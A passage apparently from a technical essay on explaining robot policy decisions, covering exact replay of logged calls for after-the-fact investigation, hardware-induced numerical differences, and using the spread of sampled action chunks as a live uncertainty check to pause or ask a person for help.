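A replay also needs the same weights, number of steps and numerical precision. A different graphics card or batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and so the last digits of a result. Sampling usually shrinks such differences, but a seed close to the border between two plans could produce the other plan when replayed. Comparing the replayed chunk with the logged one would show whether this had happened.

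With an exact replay, the investigator can spend minutes on a single call, use hundreds of seeds and test shortcuts against the full gradient. The investigator can also choose which output number to trace after the event. After a collision, for example, they can ask what determined the gripper's height at the moment of contact, even if nobody thought to monitor it. Only the few calls worth investigating need this much computation.

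An explanation must be ready before the robot acts if the robot is to use it to pause, ask a person for help or move its camera for a better view. A person could not read a saliency map in a fraction of a second, so in most cases an automatic rule would have to interpret the result. That rule would need its own tests to show that it stops bad actions without interrupting too many good ones.

A live check may not need gradients. Generating 16 chunks instead of one added only 39 milliseconds in Black, Galliker and Levine's measurements. The spread of those chunks can show that the policy is uncertain, as in Römer and colleagues' failure detector. The robot could use that spread to decide when to stop, and someone can use the log later to work out what in the scene caused the uncertainty.
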